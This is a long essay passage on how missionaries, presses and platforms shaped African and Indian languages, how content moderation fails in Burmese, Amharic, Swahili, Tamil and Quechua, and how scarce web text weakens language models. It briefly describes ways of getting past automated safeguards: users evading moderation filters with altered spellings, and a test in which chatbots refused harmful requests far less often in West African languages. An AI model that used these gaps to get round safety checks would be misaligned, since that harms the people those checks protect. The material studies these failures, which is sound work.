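The historian Diana Jeater, in *Speaking Like a Native* (2001), calls Shona a colonial invention that missionaries and officials made on paper from closely related vernaculars. She shows that by the 1920s the government distrusted white people, many of them poor Afrikaans-speaking farmers, who had learned the language from African neighbours. It preferred them to learn from books by white experts, and the chief native commissioner set an examination for white schoolboys that had no spoken part. Africans still spoke as they liked, but officials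 and missionaries decided what counted as correct Shona.

Some of the people Doke marginalised never accepted his classification. Dube (2020), in *Language, Resistance and Multilingualism in Post-Colonial Zimbabwe*, traces how Kalanga speakers resisted a policy of recognising only Shona and Ndebele alongside English, which continued after colonial rule ended. Two Kalanga associations, one relaunched in 1980 and the other founded in 2005, campaigned until schools began to teach the language. According to one group's own account, *The history of promoting Kalanga*, years of lobbying produced a favourable policy, but activists then found that they had no practical tools for carrying it out and had to organise the writing of books themselves.

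Ndau speakers won recognition later and have gained less from it. Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution lists Ndau among the country's 16 official languages, which ended its official status as a dialect of Shona. For *Evaluating the status of the Ndau language in education*, Mudenda and Ugwuanyi (2024) chose four primary schools in the two districts where most of Zimbabwe's Ndau speakers live, and interviewed 16 teachers, pupils, parents and linguists. All of them said that Shona was the only indigenous language the schools taught. Some teachers used Ndau words in their Shona lessons because they considered Ndau just a dialect. Four schools are too few to represent the whole region, but the reported obstacles, including a lack of textbooks and trained teachers, are what one would expect after Ndau was officially classed as a dialect for 82 years.

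### Union Igbo

Crowther also oversaw the first mission work in Igbo, the main language of south-eastern Nigeria. He did not speak it, and early translators used a form that freed slaves had developed in Sierra Leone, which nobody in the Igbo homeland spoke as a mother tongue. After Crowther died in 1891, the Church Missionary Society tried to combine the living dialects instead. According to the timeline *A History of the Igbo Language*, its "Union Igbo" used words that speakers of the Onitsha, Owerri, Unwana, Arochukwu and Bonny dialects understood. Thomas Dennis, an English archdeacon, and his Igbo assistants published the complete Bible in this form in 1913.

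Igwe and Obiakor, in *The historical emergence of 'Union Igbo Bible'*, credit this translation as the first bold attempt to standardise Igbo. Churches used it for more than half a century, but few people loved its language because it was nobody's own speech. The novelist Chinua Achebe, whose father had worked for the mission that produced the translation, was still denouncing it in 1999. Protestants and Catholics also adopted rival spellings, a dispute Nigerian officials did not settle until 1961. Ugorji, in *Dialect Communities and Language Vitality*, reports that dissatisfaction with such language planning lasted more than seventy years and crippled creative writing and publishing in Igbo.

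The difference between Yoruba and Igbo seems to reflect political history as well as the translators' choices. A native speaker based written Yoruba on two dialects that were already close, while an Englishman tried to merge five Igbo dialects. The Yoruba also had large towns and the memory of an empire whose speech carried prestige, whereas most Igbo communities governed themselves village by village and had no capital whose dialect the others might copy. The Shona case supports this. When a missionary translated the New Testament into "Union Shona" in 1941, he found that he could not combine the dialects into one language, so he wrote essentially in Karanga and included elements of the others where he could.

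### Did the presses leave a mark on politics?

Missions printed the first newspapers for African readers, beginning with a Xhosa quarterly in 1837. Editors who wanted to write about politics soon came into conflict with the missions that sponsored them. John Tengo Jabavu edited *Isigidimi samaXhosa*, a paper printed at the Lovedale mission in South Africa, and left to found *Imvo Zabantsundu* ("The African Opinion") in 1884. It was the country's first black-owned newspaper, though white liberals helped to finance it. When the Cape parliament removed many Africans from the electoral roll in 1887, Jabavu used his paper to lead the protests, and Xhosa speakers nicknamed the law "the sewing up of the mouth".

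Cagé and Rueda asked whether such beginnings still affect politics. They took the locations of 723 Protestant missions in sub-Saharan Africa from a 1903 atlas, which recorded a printing press at 27 of them. They matched these sites with interviews of about 47,000 adults in 19 countries, conducted in 2005 and 2008 for the Afrobarometer opinion survey.

Missionaries preferred places with good farmland, a mild climate and dense population, so comparing people near missions with everyone else would be misleading. The economists therefore included only people living within 100 kilometres of a mission, about 28,600 of them for the question on newspapers. They compared those living closer to a mission with a press to those living further from one, allowing for their distance from mission schools and clinics, geography and the history of the slave trade.

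People who lived closer to a press read newspapers more, trusted their fellow citizens more and had more schooling, but these effects are small. Each standard deviation of closeness was associated with increases of 5.3, 8.1 and 6.3 per cent of a standard deviation, respectively. In an area where 38 per cent of people read a newspaper at least once a month, someone living half as far from a press as an otherwise similar person is an estimated 1.7 percentage points more likely to do so.

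In the democracies in Cagé and Rueda's sample, living near a mission press made no detectable difference to whether people registered or voted. Participation in collective action or marches was higher closer to a press, by about 1.9 points for each halving of the distance. Cagé and Rueda suggest that an effect on turnout may be hidden because people overreport voting. That is possible, but the study does not show that the presses raised turnout.

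The greatest threat to the inference is that missions with presses differed in other ways. They averaged 1.6 schools each, compared with 0.3 at the others, had more clinics, and stood closer to old cities. The economists therefore paired each mission that had a press with the most similar mission that did not. The newspaper result remained, but the schooling result was no longer statistically significant. The gap in trust also remained, but it came mainly from low trust close to the missions without presses, not from trust rising close to a press. That is not quite what one would expect if printing built trust. Living near the 30 largest missions made no difference to newspaper reading, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

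Two other findings suggest that printing itself mattered. The newspaper effect was concentrated around the 18 presses for which a 1923 catalogue lists publications, and it was just as large when the sample was restricted to former British colonies. However, the study covers only 27 presses, and the towns around them must have changed over a century in ways that atlases do not record. The study does not separate people whose own language the mission printed from neighbours who had to read another group's language, so it cannot show how the choice of a standard affected political participation.

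### The cost of a distant official language

Most African governments kept English, French or Portuguese as an official language after independence. In *Language Policy and Human Development* (2016), the political scientist David Laitin and the economist Rajesh Ramachandran estimated how much this harms human development. They measured the distance between each group's mother tongue and the official language by counting the branches the two share on the family tree of languages. The distance is 0 for the same language and 1 for unrelated languages. A country's score is the average over its population. If 60 per cent of people speak the official language at home and 40 per cent speak an unrelated one, the score is 0.4. In most of Africa it is close to 1.

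Countries with higher scores had less schooling and worse health, even after Laitin and Ramachandran allowed for many other differences. They calculated that if Zambia replaced English with Mambwe, a language of its far north, as its official language, it would rise 44 places in the United Nations' human development ranking. Mambwe has few speakers, but it belongs to the same Bantu family as Zambia's main languages, so nearly all Zambians speak a language closer to it than to English.

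Poor countries may be more likely to keep a colonial language. To address this, Laitin and Ramachandran used an instrument, as Binzel and colleagues did for vernacular printing. They chose each country's distance from the places where people invented writing, since societies far from them were less likely to have a written language of their own to adopt at independence. But that distance may well affect development in other ways, because those places were also early centres of farming and government. Their data on individuals in India and 11 African countries are more convincing. People whose mother tongue differed more from the official language, or who encountered the official language less often, had worse results in education, health, work and wealth. These outcomes don't measure political voice, but a citizen who left school early because lessons were in English will also struggle with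 a ballot paper or a law in English.

Radio could reach people who could not read or did not know the official language. In 1949 a British official in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, persuaded a battery manufacturer to make a cheap radio, known as the Saucepan Special, and a station in Lusaka broadcast to listeners in several African languages. But stations were expensive, and governments could control them more easily than newspapers. The private station that urged Hutus to kill Tutsis in Rwanda in 1994 broadcast in Kinyarwanda, which nearly all Rwandans speak. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of participation in the genocide to its broadcasts.

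### India's newspaper revolution

In the 1950s the Indian government redrew the states largely along linguistic lines, which gave the larger regional languages official status in their own states. Telugu, for instance, became the main language of Andhra Pradesh, in the south. For twenty years newspapers took little advantage of this change. English dailies had the prestige and most of the advertising, and the Indian-language press was small.

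*India's Newspaper Revolution* (Jeffrey, 2000) describes the growth of Indian-language newspapers after 1977. Daily newspaper sales roughly tripled relative to population between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, and most of the growth was in Indian languages. Part of the reason was that newspapers in Indian scripts became easier to print. These scripts join letters and vowel signs into so many combinations that a compositor needed several hundred pieces of metal type. Computer typesetting and offset printing removed that need, and owners could send finished pages to presses in small towns and print there overnight. Literacy also rose, from 44 per cent in 1981 to 65 per cent in 2001, and more families could afford a paper. Jeffrey also points to an appetite for political news after Indira Gandhi's government, which had censored the press during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, lost power. Publishers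 competing for advertisers then sought readers in the villages.

The Telugu daily *Eenadu*, which the businessman Ramoji Rao founded in 1974, went furthest in covering local news. By the end of the 1980s it was printing separate pages for each district, with stories from paid part-time reporters in small towns. People could now read complaints about a broken pump or a corrupt official in their own area. *Eenadu* backed a new regional party, Telugu Desam, which won the 1983 state election nine months after its founding. In 1992 the paper gave heavy coverage to a campaign that village women had started against the sale of arrack, a cheap spirit, and this spread the campaign from one district to the rest. The state banned arrack the following year.

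Jeffrey's evidence comes from circulation figures and interviews with owners, editors and reporters, and it cannot separate the effects of newspapers from those of rising literacy and income. Some of the results were harmful. In 1990 several Hindi dailies printed inflated reports of killings at Ayodhya, the site of a dispute between Hindus and Muslims, and India's press council censured them. Jeffrey also found almost no Dalits, members of the castes once called untouchable, among the journalists, though they made up about a sixth of the population.

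Like Xhosa readers with *Imvo*, Telugu speakers gained a press that their politicians had to answer to, because people who spoke the language owned it and chose what to print. But they did not all gain equally. Newspapers and films treated the speech of the coastal districts as standard Telugu, and film-makers gave the dialect of Telangana, the inland region around Hyderabad, to clowns and villains. This mockery became a grievance of the movement for a separate Telangana state. In 2011 the movement's supporters launched their own daily, *Namasthe Telangana*, in the region's idiom. Telangana became a state in 2014.

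## Small languages on the internet and the moderation of their speech, 1995 to 2026

*Namasthe Telangana* needed backers with money to pay for reporters, paper and presses. By the time it launched in 2011, anyone with a phone and a Facebook account could publish in Telugu for almost nothing. The internet had removed most of the cost that kept small languages out of print. But much of this publishing was on platforms owned by a few companies, mostly American, which decide which posts stay up, often without being able to read them.

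### Unicode, keyboards and cheap phones

A computer stores each letter as a number. In the 1990s, people who wrote Tamil or Burmese on the web usually relied on fonts that reused the numbers of Latin letters, and the assignments varied from font to font. Readers without the right font saw meaningless characters, and search engines could not process the text correctly. Unicode, a standard that a consortium of technology companies first published in 1991, gives each character its own number, whatever the script. As browsers and operating systems adopted it in the 2000s, text in most scripts became readable and searchable on any machine. Volunteers started Wikipedia editions in hundreds of languages, and by 2019 Google's phone keyboard covered more than 900 language varieties.

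Myanmar adopted Unicode late. Most people there typed Burmese in a font called Zawgyi, which numbers characters differently from Unicode and uses some of the numbers that Unicode reserves for minority languages such as Shan and Mon. Warofka (2018), a Facebook manager, wrote in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that Myanmar was the only country with a significant online presence that had not settled on Unicode. Zawgyi made it harder for Facebook's software to find abusive posts, and it left the country's other languages with less support than Burmese. The government began an official switch to Unicode only in October 2019.

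Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports that 1.1 per cent of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2012. The next year the government let in two foreign phone companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Operators also let customers use Facebook without paying for data, so for many people Facebook was the whole internet.

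### Publics in Swahili and Quechua

On the Tanzanian site JamiiForums, which began in 2006, strangers argue about politics, mostly in Swahili and often under false names. In 2008 its members circulated allegations about a government power contract with a company called Richmond, and the prime minister resigned after a parliamentary inquiry. Newspapers and members of parliament were also pursuing the story, so the forum was not solely responsible, but its discussions clearly reached people in power. Police arrested the site's co-founder Maxence Melo in 2016 after he refused to reveal users' identities. The site went offline for some weeks in 2018 under new licensing rules, and in September 2025 the regulator suspended its licence for 90 days.

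JamiiForums also moderates differently from the big platforms. It relies mainly on people, not software, and assigns posts to moderators who know the country the posts come from, according to *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit. JamiiForums has about three million users, and it is unclear whether its method would work for a platform with a thousand times as many.

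Online speech in Quechua, a family of related indigenous languages in the Andes with about 10 million speakers, is closer to Fraser's idea of a counterpublic. Quechua speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they post music, language lessons and arguments about indigenous rights, partly to make a Quechua identity visible in places where Spanish dominates. Some also said they get more harassment when they post in Quechua than in Spanish. The interviews show that such a public exists, but not how large it is or whether any government listens to it.

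### Facebook in Myanmar

Platforms moderate content by removing, demoting or labelling users' posts. Large platforms first scan new posts with software, then send doubtful posts, and those that users report, to human reviewers. Both the software and the reviewers need to be able to interpret the language of a post.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and some 700,000 people fled. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) drew on 875 in-depth interviews, satellite images and authenticated documents. The mission held the army primarily responsible. It also called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate, in a passage quoted in Opinio Juris'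 *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). Among other things, it criticized the company for having too few moderators and systems that could not handle some fonts.

How much of the violence Facebook caused is unknown. The mission traced the persecution back decades, and the 2012 hate campaign it described also used printed publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops, at a time when hardly anyone in the country was online. The study of Rwandan radio used differences in reception caused by hills to estimate how broadcasts affected participation in the violence. Nobody has done a comparable study of Facebook in Myanmar, so there is no estimate of how many people joined the violence because of what they read.

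According to Reuters, Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and by the end of that year there were about four, for 7.3 million active users. In June 2018, ten months after the army's campaign began, the outsourced team in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing posts from 18 million users, or about one reviewer for every 300,000 users. Warofka reported in November 2018 that the company had hired 99 native speakers. Activists and researchers had been warning Facebook since 2013.

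Before Facebook hired these people, reports about Burmese posts often went to reviewers who read only English, and the reporting form was also in English. Automatic translation was unreliable. Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool had turned an August 2017 post urging people to kill every Muslim they saw into a remark about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, but a company official acknowledged that its systems had trouble with Burmese script. Working with a human rights centre at Berkeley, Reuters found more than 1,000 abusive posts, comments and images still online in August 2018, some of them six years old.

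Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, which kept editorial control and interviewed 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook staff. The assessment concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. A post on the law blog Opinio Juris called the assessment anodyne.

As one measure of progress, Warofka reported that in the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar and had found 63 per cent of them before any user reported them, up from 13 per cent at the end of 2017. The increase shows that the software had improved. But the percentage counts only posts on which Facebook acted, so it does not measure how much hate speech both the software and users missed.

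### Ethiopia and the Kenyan advertisements

People made the same complaint during Ethiopia's civil war of 2020 to 2022. In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts named him and made accusations against him. His son says he reported the posts and that Facebook did not remove them in time. The son sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Kenya, where contractors moderated posts from the region, and in April 2025 the Kenyan High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

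Outsiders can rarely see how moderation works, so the campaign group Global Witness tested it by submitting advertisements containing hate speech and withdrawing them before publication. Meta says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard than ordinary posts, so failing to catch these suggests that its moderation of posts is worse. In Ethiopia the group submitted Amharic advertisements calling for the murder of Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people, and Facebook approved them, as it had approved similar ones in Myanmar.

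Before Kenya's August 2022 election, Global Witness and Foxglove, a legal nonprofit in London, repeated the test in English and Swahili. *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections*, in the newspaper Nation, reports that they submitted ten advertisements in each language, using real examples of hate speech that called for rape, slaughter and beheading. Facebook immediately approved all ten Swahili advertisements. It first rejected some of the English ones, but only for profanity and poor grammar, and approved them after the testers corrected the language and left in the calls for killing.

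Facebook failed this test in both languages, and the only difference was that a check for swearing and grammar worked in English. Writers on language gaps often cite the test as proof that moderation works in English and fails elsewhere, which the result does not quite support. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026), for instance, calls the result the predictable outcome of a system optimised for English. The test also used only twenty advertisements, too few to estimate an error rate.

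Meta replied, according to WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*, that it had dedicated teams of Swahili speakers and detection software, and that both people and machines make mistakes. It said it had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of hate speech in Kenya in the six months to April 2022. Global Witness then resubmitted one advertisement in each language, and Facebook approved both.

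A Kenyan government agency gave Facebook seven days to comply with the law or face suspension, according to Global Witness' *Facebook failure to act on hate speech ahead of Kenyan election shocking* (2022). Ministers refused to shut the platform down, which would have silenced all its users. Later Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote to the campaigners that their report had helped the company improve its AI systems. Foxglove welcomed this in *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) but pointed out that Meta still would not say how much hate speech had got through.

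### Why weak tools make both mistakes

In a poorly served language, platforms both leave incitement up and take lawful speech down, so more of one error does not mean less of the other.

Most moderation software scores each post by how likely it is to break the rules, and the company chooses the score above which it acts. Raising that threshold flags fewer lawful posts but misses more violations, and reducing both errors requires a better classifier. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts incite violence. A good classifier might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag one lawful post in a thousand, or about 10. A poor one gives many lawful posts high scores and many violent ones low scores, so to catch the same 90 it might have to flag one lawful post in 20, or nearly 500. If the company raised the threshold until the poor classifier flagged only 10 lawful posts, it might catch only 20 of the violent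 ones.

Moderation tools work poorly in these languages partly because there is little data, and the data that exist are often the wrong kind. Much of the Tamil text available for training is formal, from government documents or classical literature, while people online write colloquial Tamil, often in Latin letters and mixed with English. Young Kenyans use Sheng, a fast-changing slang based on Swahili. Tamil, Swahili and Quechua also express in one word what takes several in English, so each form of a word appears rarely in the data, and a list of banned words misses most variants.

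*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports that 22 AI researchers and practitioners who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua described these problems. They also blamed the platforms for restricting access to the posts that researchers need.

Human reviewers make both mistakes for similar reasons. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about half a minute for each. Tunisians handled posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most of the Swahili from Tanzania. Reviewers working in Quechua applied rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, which did not cover Quechua insults that had no Spanish equivalent.

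### Four languages compared

The Center for Democracy and Technology studied these four languages over 18 months. Its researchers interviewed users, moderators, activists and company staff, held roundtables with language technology specialists, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users between April 2024 and March 2025. Regional partner organisations helped them find participants.

| Language | Speakers | Countries surveyed | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech | Worried about removals |
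|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 80 million | India, Sri Lanka | 58% | 82% | 78% |
| Quechua | 10 million | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 42% | 77% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 41% | 77% | 62% |
| Swahili | 80 million | Kenya, Tanzania | 22% | 76% | 50% |

People in all four groups worried about hate speech about equally, but their experience of having posts removed varied widely. The number of speakers does not explain the difference, since Tamil and Swahili have about the same number. Politics probably matters more. Elswah and colleagues point to the legal power of governments in Tamil-speaking countries to demand removals, and many Maghrebi users linked the restrictions on their posts to the war in Gaza. Two thirds of the Tamil users who had lost posts thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions.

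These figures are not error rates, because the participants were not a random sample, they judged for themselves whether a removal was unfair, and no English-speaking group answered the same questions. The interviews are better evidence of how moderation goes wrong. One user reported abusive messages, which the platform left up, but when the user posted screenshots of them, the platform took the screenshots down. Tamil users from oppressed castes said that platforms left up well-known slurs against them that they had reported, and others noted that American companies' rules against harassment did not mention caste.

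To avoid moderation, Tamil users put asterisks or spaces inside words, and Maghrebi users wrote Arabic without its dots or used a watermelon emoji for Palestine. Some Quechua speakers found that they could say in Quechua what a platform would remove in Spanish, since nobody seemed to be reading it. This neglect gave them some freedom, but it also protected people who abused them.

Hiring more people who know the region does not solve the problem either. TikTok adapts some rules to each country, so Kenyans may post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians may not. Moderators found these differences hard to remember. Rules that follow local norms also tend to work against people who want to change those norms, such as gay people or women's rights campaigners.

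### Have language models narrowed the gap?

Language models ought to help, because they can take context into account and, thanks to cross-lingual transfer, need fewer labelled posts in each language. Companies had already begun using them for Quechua by the time of the Center's study, and one company's representative said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them. Linguists and developers who worked on Quechua were surprised, because they did not think the technology was ready.

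The limited evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that the gap has closed. Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, cites evaluations in which language models rated the toxicity of posts less reliably in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In 2026 Olofsson described a test in which models refused harmful requests less than half as often in some West African languages as in English. That test concerned chatbots' own safeguards, not the removal of posts, but both depend on recognising harm in the language being used.

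Moderation error rates by language are mostly unavailable. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, including Irish and Maltese, but not for Burmese, Amharic or Quechua. Meta publishes its worldwide enforcement figures without a breakdown by country.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) comes closest to measuring the moderation of Burmese. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. After a month, 132 were gone, though users may have deleted some of these themselves. The group reported the other 100 through ordinary user accounts, and Facebook removed three. Appeals removed another 13, which left 84 posts, or 36 per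 cent, still online. Facebook rejected most of the reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours, so the researchers suspected that they had been closed automatically at a deadline, without review, but could not confirm this. The study did not compare Burmese with English or look for lawful posts that Facebook had wrongly removed.

Meanwhile, Meta said in January 2025 that 10 to 20% of its removals might have been mistakes, and that its software would now focus on illegal and very serious content. It had also begun using language models to check some removals before they were made, which does more to protect lawful speech than to catch missed incitement. Its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Meta did not break down the earlier mistakes by language, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Tamil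 users now lose fewer posts. The new policy also relies more on users' reports to find hate speech, and in Burmese 3% of reports succeeded.

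## How uneven text becomes uneven models, 2018 to 2026

Moderation software does badly in Burmese and Amharic partly because its developers had little text to train it on, and the same shortage affects chatbots. Developers take text from the web, filter it, sort it by language and cut it into tokens for pretraining. They then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Small languages are at a disadvantage at almost every step, although cross-lingual transfer makes up for much of the loss.

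### Collecting and sorting web pages

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has copied public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its software finds pages by following links. Common Crawl reports that some crawls started from the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and went no more than six links deep, so they will miss many small sites that few others link to. To compensate, it added two or three million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages.

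Developers then remove duplicates, spam and pages that look badly written, using rules that suit the languages they had in mind. In 2019 Google researchers built an English corpus called C4 by keeping only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. Thai writers normally leave out full stops, so this rule would have discarded most Thai text, and Google dropped the rule when it made a multilingual version.

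Another program guesses the language of each page, usually from how often short sequences of letters occur. Even a very accurate program can fill a rare language's collection with text in other languages. Suppose a crawl of a billion pages contains 1,000 pages in Fijian. If the program wrongly labels one in 100,000 of the other pages as Fijian, it adds about 10,000 mislabelled pages, and some 90 per cent of the "Fijian" collection is in another language. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on language models outside English, cites research from 2020 that found error rates of around 95 per cent for many low-resource languages. It calls the problem circular, because the program needs text in a language to learn to recognise it.

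For *CommonLID* (2026), more than 80 native speakers labelled lines of web text in 109 language varieties, and language identification still performed poorly for many of those varieties.

The clean text that remains often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and records of parliament. *Lost in Translation* points out that none of these represents a language as a whole. Because the Bible makes up a large share of this text, a model may learn Shona or Igbo partly from the mixture of dialects that missionaries settled on. Parliamentary records exist only for languages that a parliament uses, so models have fewer examples of formal political speech to learn from in languages without official status.

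### How much text each language contributes

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of 30 languages, list each language's share of the pages in a Common Crawl archive from March 2026. English has 41 per cent, Nepali 0.053 per cent and Fijian 0.0001 per cent. If a developer drew 10 trillion tokens from the web in those proportions, English would supply about 4.1 trillion, Nepali 5.3 billion and Fijian 10 million. This is a realistic size for a training corpus, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Dividing by the number of speakers gives a different order:

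| Language | Speakers | Common Crawl share | Tokens out of 10 trillion | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 41.06% | 4.1 trillion | 2,700 |
| German | 135 million | 5.98% | 598 billion | 4,400 |
| Nepali | 32 million | 0.053% | 5.3 billion | 170 |
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% | 4.9 billion | 58 |
| Icelandic | 370,000 | 0.038% | 3.8 billion | 10,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 million | 0.010% | 1 billion | 13 |
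| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% | 300 million | 23 |
| Fijian | 350,000 | 0.0001% | 10 million | 29 |

English has about 775 times as much text as Nepali and 410,000 times as much as Fijian, whose 10 million tokens are roughly the length of ten Bibles. Icelandic has more than three quarters as much text as Tamil, although it has less than half a per cent as many speakers. Nearly everyone in Iceland is online, and schools, newspapers and the government all use Icelandic. Kymlicka thought a language needed these conditions for democratic debate.

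These figures are rough because they count pages, which vary in length, and because the program that identified the languages probably undercounted those in non-Latin scripts. Developers also train on different proportions of languages than the web contains, for instance by repeating text in small languages.

Even the English share is uncertain. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives English as the language of 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), by OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, puts English at 22 per cent of pages on the million most visited sites, using software designed to account for multilingual sites. Even at 22 per cent, English would have more than 400 times Nepali's present share.

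### Tokenisers, price and quality

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, often of 100,000 to 250,000. To make the list, developers typically start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. They find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, add it to the list as a new token, and repeat until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while most words in rarer languages remain split into several tokens.

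The English sentence "I will vote tomorrow" is usually four tokens, one for each word. The Nepali version, "म भोलि मतदान गर्छु", also has four words, but its 15 letters and signs take three bytes each, which makes 48 bytes with the spaces. A tokeniser with no Nepali combinations in its vocabulary would cut it into 48 tokens, one for each byte. Current tokenisers include many such combinations and need far fewer tokens, but usually still more than for English. Tokenisers can also split words in the wrong places in languages that use Latin script. In Swahili the sentence is "Nitapiga kura kesho", and a tokeniser might cut the first word into *nit*, *ap* and *iga*, although its meaningful parts are *ni* (I), *ta* (will) and *piga* (cast).

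Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and a model produces its answer one token at a time. A language that needs three times as many tokens for the same text therefore costs about three times as much to use, and answers in it take longer. A long document in that language, such as a draft law, may also exceed the number of tokens the model can take in at once.

Burkert and colleagues measured how many tokens different companies' tokenisers use per character, compared with English. European languages close to English needed about 1.1 times as many tokens, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean about 2.5 to 4.7 times as many. Google's tokeniser needed at most 3.4 times as many tokens as for English, even for Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. The tokenisers of Mistral, a French developer, and the chipmaker Nvidia needed 10 to 13 times as many for Tigrinya and Khmer,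 the language of Cambodia. At the same price per token, a Cambodian newspaper could pay one supplier about six times as much as another to process the same text. Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between tokenisers on the same text, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

Researchers disagree about whether splitting words into more pieces also makes a model's answers worse. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2021), Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues compared multilingual models with single-language models across nine languages. They concluded that a tokeniser made for the language mattered about as much as the amount of training text. But in *Why Do Language Models Perform Worse for Morphologically Complex Languages?* (2024), Arnett and Bergen found no evidence that splitting words at points that don't match their meaningful parts did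 harm. They found some sign that a tokeniser's quality matters, but the gap between languages shrank most when the languages had equivalent amounts of training text. The languages with the worst tokenisation often have the least text, so the two effects are hard to separate. Chinese and Japanese need several times as many tokens per character as English, yet models handle both well, so a high token count alone does not make a model bad at a language.

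### What transfers between languages and what does not

Current chatbots can hold a sensible conversation in Nepali even though their developers have far less Nepali text than English. One reason is that extra text brings diminishing returns. In Burkert and colleagues' tests, translation quality rises roughly with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in text goes with a similar gain. English's share is about three tenfold increases above Nepali's and between five and six above Fijian's.

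Cross-lingual transfer also shrinks the gap. A model uses the same parameters for every language. Numerals, names, loanwords and pages that exist in several languages link those languages within the model. It can learn from English text what a constitution is and how to summarise a document, so it needs Nepali text mainly to learn Nepali words and grammar.

Transfer can help even between languages that all have little data. Nguepi Nguefack, Finkelstein and Sakayo (2025), in *Pretraining Strategies using Monolingual and Parallel Data for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, built a translation model for Lingala, which people speak in the two Congos. Pretraining it on several languages made its translations significantly better. But *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) describes a "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of limited size gets worse at individual languages when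 it trains on many, because the languages share its capacity and interfere with one another.

A model cannot transfer a fact from one language to another if nobody has written it down in any language the model trained on, and this affects local facts most. Nepal has 753 local governments, divided into wards with elected chairs. Someone applying for a citizenship certificate usually needs a letter of recommendation from the ward office. English pages contain much more about American voter registration or British passports than about this process, so a model's answer might be fluent but describe the wrong procedure. A candidate for ward chair may appear on only a few pages, all in Nepali, and a model that has seen the name in one script may not recognise it in another.

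Law also limits transfer because it depends on the country, not the language. Tamil speakers in India, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Singapore live under different laws, and a question in Tamil may not show which country's laws apply. So transfer improves a model's grammar and general knowledge much more than its knowledge of who is standing for election, which office to visit and what the local rules are. People need this local information to meet the first test of political voice, which is being informed.

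### Instruction and safety training

A newly pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, then pay people to compare the model's answers and train it further to give the kind those people prefer. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

Burkert and colleagues identify ten languages for which every major developer does this work specially: English, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Brazilian Portuguese, Polish, Korean and Arabic. The amount of available text does not fully explain the list. It includes Korean and Arabic, which account for 0.84 and 0.65 per cent of Common Crawl pages, but omits Czech, with 1.15 per cent, and Indonesian, with 1.10 per cent and about 200 million speakers. Companies could therefore give Indonesian the same treatment without waiting for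 more Indonesian text online.

For most other languages, developers rely heavily on transfer. Instruction following transfers well, and a model trained to do it mostly with English examples will usually answer a Nepali question in Nepali. Refusals seem to transfer less reliably, judging by the test in West African languages that Olofsson described. The people who compare answers also influence what a model treats as a polite or balanced answer about politics. If most of them work in English, their sense of balance will probably carry over into other languages.

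### Machine-translated text on the web

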